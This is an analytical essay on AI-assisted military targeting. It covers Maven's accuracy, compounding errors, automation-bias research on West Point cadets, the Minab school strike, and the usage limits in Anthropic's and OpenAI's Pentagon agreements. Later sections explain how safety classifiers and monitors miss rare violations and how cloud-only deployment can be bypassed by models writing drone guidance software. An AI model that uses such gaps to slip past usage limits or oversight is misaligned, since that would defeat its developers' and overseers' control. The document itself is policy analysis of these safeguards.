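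The best public identification rates since then are Bloomberg's, which are 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer rate. Lucy Suchman wrote in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* (Issues in Science and Technology) that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details outsiders would need to judge whether AI targeting is valid. Khlaaf also told PBS that research shows commercial general-purpose models are much less accurate than military models built for a single purpose. She did not name the research, and neither *ARMOR 2025* nor the published DASH results compare the two kinds of model on the same task.

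The public evidence on translation is anecdotal. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic messages. In her account, a model confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list before someone caught the mistake. A small translation error can therefore put lives at risk, but this example doesn't show how often that happens.

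Even a published identification rate could mislead, because most of what a drone films is not a target. Suppose a program classifies 95 percent of missile launchers and 95 percent of trucks correctly, and an area contains 100 launchers and 9,900 trucks. The program will flag 95 launchers and mistake 495 trucks for launchers, so only about 16 percent of its alerts will be correct.

### Errors in a chain

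Khlaaf described AI targeting to Democracy Now! as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. Errors add up in such a chain even if every program is good. Suppose one program translates an intercepted call correctly 95 percent of the time, another finds the caller's car in drone video 90 percent of the time, and a third matches the car to the right building 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and a nomination needs all three steps, the chain would be right about 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), and about 188 of every 1,000 nominations would be wrong before anyone reviewed them.

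The tool that scored 97 percent in the Air Force experiment generated options, which is only one of 13 steps in the planning framework the service used. If each step were right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would be right 67 percent of the time.

The result is somewhat different if the errors are related. In the targeting example, the chain is right at best 90 percent of the time, if the translation and matching errors all fall on cases the video program also gets wrong, and at worst 80 percent, if no two errors fall on the same case. The larger danger is that the accuracy rates themselves drop, for instance because an enemy jams the radios and hides the cars on the same day. If each step were right 70 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the chain would be right only about a third of the time.

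Cross-checking can help much more if it uses independent information. Suppose analysts compare each of the 1,000 nominations with a recent photograph and catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, but also discard 5 percent of the right ones. About 38 wrong nominations and 772 right ones remain, so fewer than 5 percent of those left are wrong. If they instead check against the same outdated database that the programs used, and catch only 20 percent of the wrong ones, about 150 wrong ones remain and make up 16 percent of the list.

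The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed well over 100 people, shows why source data matters. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, links the strike to aging databases and a missed note that the building was a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the building, but a program that relied on the outdated entry would have repeated the mistake. Some targeting experts hope that automatically comparing targeting data with public sources such as Google Maps will flag such cases for a person to review.

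At the current speed of operations, even a small error rate can produce many mistakes. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterward. If 19 percent of 5,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers would have to catch 950 mistakes a day. This calculation is only an illustration, because the Pentagon has not published Maven's actual error rate.

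Outsiders can't calculate the failure rate of the whole system either. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths. Airwars and The Independent had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare how often those strikes and others fail. Khlaaf told PBS that such a record would be trivial to engineer.

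### Whether people are the right yardstick

Supporters of military AI argue that it only has to make fewer mistakes than people do. In a book excerpt published in Breaking Defense (2026), Manson describes their claim that algorithms will limit civilian and friendly-fire deaths. One member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told her that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human", he said. Another member blamed Google's resistance to the project for an American drone strike, made without Maven, that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal.

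The Kabul strike shows that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI, but not that Maven would have prevented this one. In tests, Maven identified 60 percent of objects and analysts identified 84 percent, which conflicts with the claim that a machine can't be worse than a person. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives don't say how. Kraus replies that one way is obvious, since AI can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but he considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

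Khlaaf and Myers West reject judging AI by comparison with people, because AI fails differently. They point out that Starr and other early risk analysts did not compare machines with people, because no group of workers could do the job of a nuclear power plant. The comparison became common when companies began to sell AI as a substitute for human labor. They also cite research on self-driving cars, where misleading comparisons with human drivers have served to justify unreliable software.

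The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose analysts misidentify 16 of every 100 vehicles, nearly always by confusing one type of tank with another. A program misidentifies only 10, but five of those are school buses that it labels as tanks. The program has the lower error rate but is much more dangerous. This example supports the critics' objection to simply comparing error rates, though it too compares a program with people. A commander choosing between them needs to know how often each is wrong on the same images and what mistakes each makes.

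There is little public information about how often people are wrong. The analysts in the Maven tests missed or misidentified 16 percent of objects. In the third DASH experiment, people under pressure produced plans that worked less than half the time, but the problems were unfamiliar to them. The Air Force test center's estimate of human error covers safety-critical work in general, not targeting. None of these figures measures how often human-chosen strikes hit the wrong target.

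A lower error rate saves lives if the number of strikes stays the same. But Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to strike more often, including in places where civilians are at risk. If analysts nominated 1,000 targets a day and got 16 percent wrong, they would make 160 mistakes. A system that nominated 5,000 and got 10 percent wrong would make 500.

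## Whether human review makes up for unreliable output

The Pentagon and its suppliers answer doubts about accuracy by pointing to the people who approve strikes, since a wrong nomination hurts nobody until someone acts on it. Anthropic has relied most openly on this distinction between nominating a target and striking it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026), published during the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. The company had offered joint research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

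Amodei did not extend this warning to Claude's existing military work, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. He also called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

Khlaaf replied that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support is superficial in practice. She wrote that often the only difference is a human in the loop, who is likely to accept the machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). She concluded that models too unreliable for autonomous weapons are also too unreliable for decision support. She applied the same reasoning to the drone-swarm technology that, by her account, Anthropic had offered to work on.

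### From autonomous weapons to target recommendations

Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets alone.
2. A model that recommends targets does the same work and makes the same mistakes.
3. Only a person's approval stands between such a mistake and a strike.
4. Because of automation bias, that person lets most of the mistakes through.
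5. Frontier models therefore make too many mistakes to recommend targets.

The conclusion depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong and the military will accept one wrong strike in 1,000. Without review, the model makes 100 times too many mistakes. If a reviewer catches half of them, the error rate is still about 50 times too high, but if the reviewer catches 99 percent, it is close to the limit. A model that is unfit to act alone can therefore be fit to advise a good reviewer. Engineers accept this in principle, since MIL-STD-882E requires less checking of software that only informs an operator, as long as several independent safeguards could catch its errors. Khlaaf's argument is strong where that condition fails, for instance because the reviewer has a few seconds per target or sees only the material that the model selected.

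Amodei also gives no estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. His reason for trusting people is that professional troops show a "critical judgment" that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise. But troops need time and information to exercise that judgment.

A model that gives advice does not necessarily do the same work as an autonomous weapon. An autonomous drone has to act on what it detects in flight, whereas analysts can watch a suspected command post for a week. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that both kinds of system affect the human role in targeting decisions but differ in the scope of their use. Among advisory models, one that summarizes intercepted messages for an analyst who also reads the originals has a much easier task than one that ranks buildings for attack.

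Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways share Khlaaf's worry about review. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, they argue that decision-support systems have received little scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that software leaves human judgment intact if it only shapes a decision. They write that people under time pressure find it hard to verify the systems' recommendations independently. They also conclude that Directive 3000.09 does not cover these systems.

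The leading models have improved since Amodei wrote, but no developer or military has published an error rate for them on target recommendation.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, mostly among civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a simple task. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape.

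After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet completed ten rounds, and the last five were harder. In most rounds, the cadet answered, received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all 25 or younger and with some university education.

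The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to check that advice. Cadets abandoned a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates include trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

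This is evidence against the premise that reviewers let most mistakes through, at least when they can see the machine's input. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI help, though they did not test this explanation.

The experiment was easier than targeting. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they heard the algorithm's, while an analyst using Maven sees the software's label first. The cadets could also check the advice against the picture, but a satellite photograph of a roof may not show who is in the building. The 8.3 percent is also not the share of errors that a reviewer would miss, because the study counted only changes of mind. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft without help and then received equally wrong advice did not count as biased, although in war the aircraft would still be lost.

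The algorithm in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Less careful review could therefore undo the gains from better models. If a model gets 10 percent of 1,000 nominations wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, 10 errors get through. If a better model gets 2 percent wrong but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 40 percent of the errors, 12 get through.

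The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). They were about as willing to follow a human analyst as an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see the greater trust in tested sources as a healthy response to evidence about quality. That is true if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other. Officers who hear that a model has passed extensive safety testing may likewise trust its target recommendations more, even if the tests had nothing to do with targets.

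The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as a measure of distrust in AI. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four out of every nine, there would be about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 the study reports. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

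People have caused harm by distrusting a system's output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### How long a review takes

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, one person can review them all in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 167 hours, which requires 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it requires 125 people.

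An army could staff longer reviews. Ten minutes of review for every nomination would require roughly doubling the 20-person Maven cell from the Army's exercises, and an hour would still leave the cell less than a tenth the size of the 2003 targeting cell. Trained analysts and secure workstations are scarce, and some targets move before anyone can finish a long check. But for buildings and other fixed targets, a 20-second review is mostly a staffing choice.

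The table shows how many wrong nominations would pass review each day, depending on how many of the 1,000 are wrong and what share of those the reviewers catch. The last column is close to the result of the earlier example, in which three fairly accurate programs worked in a chain.

| Share of errors caught | 50 wrong | 100 wrong | 200 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 50 | 100 |
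| 90 percent | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The Air Force test center's estimate of human error in safety-critical work, 0.001 to 0.1, gives a rough idea of which rows are realistic. If 100 nominations a day are wrong, reviewers with an error rate of 0.001 would let one through every ten days, and reviewers with a rate of 0.1 would let through ten a day. That range would be optimistic for reviewers who have 20 seconds per target or no independent source.

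No public study measures how the catch rate changes with review time, and the effect surely depends on the question. The cadets needed only a few seconds to compare a wing with a diagram. An analyst might need an hour of searching records to find out whether a former barracks is now a clinic, and in 20 seconds she could do little more than check that the building exists.

Two reviewers who each catch 90 percent of errors independently would together catch 99 percent, but not if they work from the same outdated file. Bad conditions can also impair both the software and the reviewer. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, and the clouds that cause the program's errors also hide the target from the person checking its output.

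Software can shorten the review itself. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, cites a Pentagon report on an AI assistant used in an Army exercise. The assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97 percent, which would reduce an hour's check to under two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time does not make a check more accurate. Both objections are fair, though a tool that quickly brought up independent information would ease the problem they describe.

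### The pace of strikes in Gaza and Iran

Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with about 770 at ten minutes per name.

Kahn and colleagues write that early reports about Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept from the system.

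If they are right, the main decision came before any review. A commander who accepts names that the software rates as 70 percent likely to be militants has in effect set a risk threshold, and a soldier who follows that rule is not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if no operator is biased. Training individual reviewers would do little to prevent such harm.

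Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the war on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. Shoker and Dorsey report that the US credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. American forces struck more targets in the first 100 hours of the war than in the first six months of the campaign against the Islamic State. They struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, seven or eight people working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each target.

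Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in the Iran war, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes his assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The time savings he described were in sifting data, not approving strikes, and he did not specify how long an approval takes or what the approver can see.

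Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut the staff who specialize in protecting civilians. Shoker and Dorsey found in its annual report to Congress that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, or about 42 a day. Shoker and Dorsey compare the tempo with the opening campaign in Iraq in 2003, citing a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day. The lower daily figure for Iran is weak evidence for either side of the argument about AI, because the campaign in Iraq included a ground invasion and nobody has separated the strikes on Iran that used AI from any that did not.

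### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and its grounds. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, and other reports put it as high as 175. At least 123 of the dead were children.

Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had provisionally concluded that US forces were responsible. According to Common Dreams, Democratic lawmakers then wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

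The first detailed accounts attributed the strike on a school in Iran to human error. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign gave this explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Los Angeles Times's findings about old databases and a missed note also supported this explanation. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target databases, did not directly address their flaws or the delay in moving to a newer one. According to The Decoder, its spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

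In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026), writing in a partisan newsletter, summarizes these findings under a headline that overstates AI's role, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

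These accounts can all be true. If a database still listed the building as a military site, Maven could have recommended it while working as Palantir designed it, and the people who approved the strike could have trusted a recommendation that only repeated the old record. Even if Maven did recommend the school, that would not show that a language model was involved, because Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system (Defense One, 2026). No public evidence shows that Claude helped select the school.

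The Pentagon could settle much of this but has not. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13. The retired general David Petraeus said on October 23 that he believed a human had made the final decision. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon's findings were still unpublished on November 26.

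In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said the use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

It is unsurprising that a supplier does not know how a classified operation used its product, and Amodei had written in February that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But his answer shows how easily a strike can meet the requirement that a human make the decision. It does so whether that person spent an hour or three seconds on the target, and even if the evidence was ten years old.

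Mistaken strikes of this kind also happened without AI targeting. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in October 2015, two years before Project Maven began, and killed at least 42 people. The other was the 2021 Kabul drone strike, also made without Maven. People checked those targets too and still made mistakes. If the reported causes of the Minab strike are correct, human review failed to catch an error there, but the case doesn't show whether the reviewers would have done better without the software.

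### The duty to take precautions

The law of war requires doing everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argued in April 2026 that a person's authorization does not by itself meet this duty, because judging whether a target is lawful takes knowledge of the particular situation. A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection only while doing so, and no fixed list of features can determine when that is.

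She objects to systems that produce finished target profiles. By the time a profile reaches the operator, she argues, the software has already determined which facts matter, and the operator lacks the background needed to understand them. Systems that only gather and display information don't have this problem, because the operator still makes the legal assessment. She concludes that a human in the loop can make profile-based targeting look more careful to the public than it is.

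Commanders could reply that they have always approved targets from files that others prepared, but a general in 1991 could ask the analyst how she knew, and she might remember that the source had been unreliable before. A targeting system that let operators open every source behind a recommendation would restore some of this ability to check, so Villar's criticism applies to particular designs rather than to decision support in general. Her claim that AI does not infer contextual information is also too broad for language models, since a model that read every analyst's note about a building might have found the one that identified the school in Minab.

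Shoker and Dorsey argue that if technology makes additional precautions feasible, it can raise the legal standard an attacker has to meet. By the same reasoning, a military that could give every nomination ten minutes by assigning 21 more people would struggle to claim that 20 seconds was all it could manage. They also want states to demonstrate before deployment that the whole arrangement works, including the operators, the data and the pace as well as the model. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a similar view of the claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people. In practice people and software produce the result together, so a comparison would have to count the errors left after review.

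Hardly anyone in the American debate openly argues for removing human review. In June 2026 Vice President Vance said that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups used the occasion to ask Congress, in a letter, for "meaningful human oversight" in the annual defense bill. The signatories included a former general counsel of the Army and a former Pentagon director of AI policy.

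At a September 16 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes researchers and human rights advocates but nobody from the Pentagon or an AI company, so the hearing produced no official account of how long approvals take.

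One of the witnesses, Deborah Brown, came from Human Rights Watch, which had already called for a moratorium. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and guarantees are in place. That would rule out Maven's recommendations however carefully people reviewed them. It would arguably still allow software that only looks for reasons to call off a strike, for example that a recent map marks the target as a school.

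## What contracts and technical safeguards guarantee

Developers offer other safeguards besides human approval. Their agreements with the Pentagon can restrict what it does with the models, and some developers run filters that block forbidden requests. Suppose again that a language model summarizes radio traffic for the crew of the anti-drone gun at the air base. Its developer could make three kinds of promise:

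- A usage promise: the air force will not use the model for a certain purpose, such as firing the gun without a person's approval.
- A refusal promise: the model will turn down certain requests, or a filter will block them.
- An accuracy promise: the model will do a stated task correctly at a stated rate, for instance by calling a friendly helicopter hostile in fewer than one summary in 10,000.

A developer's red lines, the uses it says it will not permit for any customer, are usage promises. Its refusal promises depend on its safety stack, which consists of refusal training, monitoring, and classifiers that scan requests and answers for forbidden content. A developer could keep both kinds of promise and a crew could still shoot down a friendly helicopter because the model summarized radio traffic incorrectly. Summarizing radio traffic crosses no red line and gives the model no reason to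 refuse, so neither safeguard would catch the error.

A developer that can't promise accuracy on a task can still ask the customer not to use the model for it. Anthropic did this with fully autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Much of what is public about Anthropic's terms comes from its lawsuits against the Pentagon, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was less restrictive than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

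Anthropic could not enforce these limits. Once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. If an officer had used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous drone, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told the company.

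The company excluded autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was too unreliable for them, whereas it excluded mass surveillance mainly over concerns about the law. Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance would therefore not cover the practice that worried him.

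Neither exclusion is precise. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". If the gun at the air base fired by itself while a soldier watched, ready to press a stop button, it would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because it would select and engage targets without further human action. But the soldier would arguably still be in the loop. Shoker considers such vagueness typical of the companies' military policies. In this case, it could have allowed the Pentagon to argue that the gun was permitted.

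### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, then required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

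From December 4 to March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Michael later said that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. His account is the Pentagon's best evidence that the restrictions could have interfered with operations, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

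Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other, since it was calling Anthropic a security risk while treating Claude as essential to national security.

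On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out, so Claude was still available to its staff when the war on Iran began the next day.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

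OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and updated on March 2, lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company believed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

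The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the permission that Anthropic refused to give. Other clauses limit that permission, but their published wording is narrower than the red lines.

| Red line | Contract wording, in substance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Information about Americans that analysts collect unintentionally |
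| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which none of these requires it |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a person's approval under the same authorities | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The clause on autonomous weapons adds little to existing rules. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, a looser standard than human control, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. If senior officials approved a weapon that selects its own targets, the Pentagon could argue that the clause would not apply because no policy required human control. A red line against directing any autonomous weapon would have covered that case.

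The clause also depends partly on policy that the Pentagon writes for itself. OpenAI says later changes can't loosen the limits because the contract refers to today's laws and policies. This is convincing for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by its date, January 25, 2023, but less so for the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy", which has no date. The contract cites the surveillance laws by year, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but lawyers usually cite that act by its original year even when they mean the amended version. A court might accept OpenAI's interpretation, but the published text doesn't settle the question.

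The surveillance clause improved within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A data broker's records may not count as private, so the clause left room for the purchases Amodei had described. On March 2 the parties added language that covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The new wording still applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. An analyst who uploads phone records from around a foreign embassy will also collect data on Americans who walked past, and could say this was not deliberate.

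One clause, citing Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, to "ensure" that they perform as intended in realistic environments. The Pentagon already had that duty, but the contract gives OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon skips the tests. The wording is stricter in one respect than the directive, which requires only "sufficient confidence". But the clause doesn't commit OpenAI to any level of accuracy or set an error rate for the Pentagon to meet. Like the directive, it may not cover a model that only summarizes intelligence, so the crew at the air base could receive radio summaries from a model that nobody had tested on radio traffic, without a breach of the clause.

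### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon on remote servers and does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer in a drone. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, and it is "confident" that its models cannot power them.

This argument is good for some weapons. A drone diving at 50 meters per second covers 100 meters while it waits two seconds for a server's reply, and a jammer can cut the link altogether, so a remote server is poorly suited to steering the last moments of an attack.

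But the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is. The gun at the air base is stationary and could be connected to a data center by cable. A slow drone could send photographs to a remote model, receive coordinates, and leave the final approach to a small onboard program. Neither weapon would need an OpenAI model on an edge device.

A model on a server can also write software that then runs on the weapon. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, cites Andon Labs research showing that models are increasingly able to write software for drones to follow a target. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic found that models could write guidance software for simulated attack drones. Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's model off the drone but does not restrict the code it writes.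 Contract terms and classifiers might still prevent such uses.

### What OpenAI can verify

OpenAI also says that its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, because it runs and updates the classifiers itself. It says engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". This gives OpenAI more oversight than Anthropic had. OpenAI complained that other companies had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which fits the San Francisco court order's description of Claude Gov fairly well.

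A classifier has access to a request and the model's answer, but not to what happens afterward. If someone asks whether there are people in a photograph, the request could come from a rescue team, an analyst who will spend an hour checking the answer, or a program that will launch a missile. The text may be the same in all three cases. To verify the red line on autonomous weapons, OpenAI would need to know whether a person decided on the strike, and the Pentagon has that information.

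Rare violations are also hard to find. Suppose the system handles a million requests a day and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones a day. If cleared staff spent ten minutes on each flag, the work would take 23 people on eight-hour shifts, and the classifier would still miss ten violations a day. OpenAI has not said how many cleared staff it assigned or what they may look at.

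If OpenAI found a violation, it could terminate the contract. The passages it published mention no audit rights or outside arbiter. The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the contract document also makes it unclear how far the Pentagon wanted the safeguards to go. OpenAI says it has full control over its safety stack and will not provide models with their guardrails off.

Amodei was much harsher in an internal memo that The Information published in March. He called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of the messaging about it as "just straight up lies". He wrote the memo to his employees on the day his own negotiations collapsed. In its post, OpenAI responded to his public statement of February 26, not the memo. OpenAI argued that its contract expressly excludes domestic surveillance and that its cloud setup excludes fully autonomous weapons. It also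 opposed the supply chain label for Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Calling the safeguards "theater" goes too far, since they include a classifier that the developer controls and a written ban on surveillance using purchased data. But OpenAI was wrong to claim certainty, because its evidence consists of contract terms and a description of the system. The safeguards may well work, but outsiders have no test results that would show whether they do.

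### Two designations and two lawsuits

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, Section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic sued on March 9, challenging the Section 3252 designation in a federal court in San Francisco and the other in the appeals court in Washington, the only court that may review designations under the 2018 act.

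The Pentagon's position was inconsistent even within that week. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notices, Michael emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had signed a memo calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

In early rulings, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her on March 26, but three judges in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation still kept contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported.

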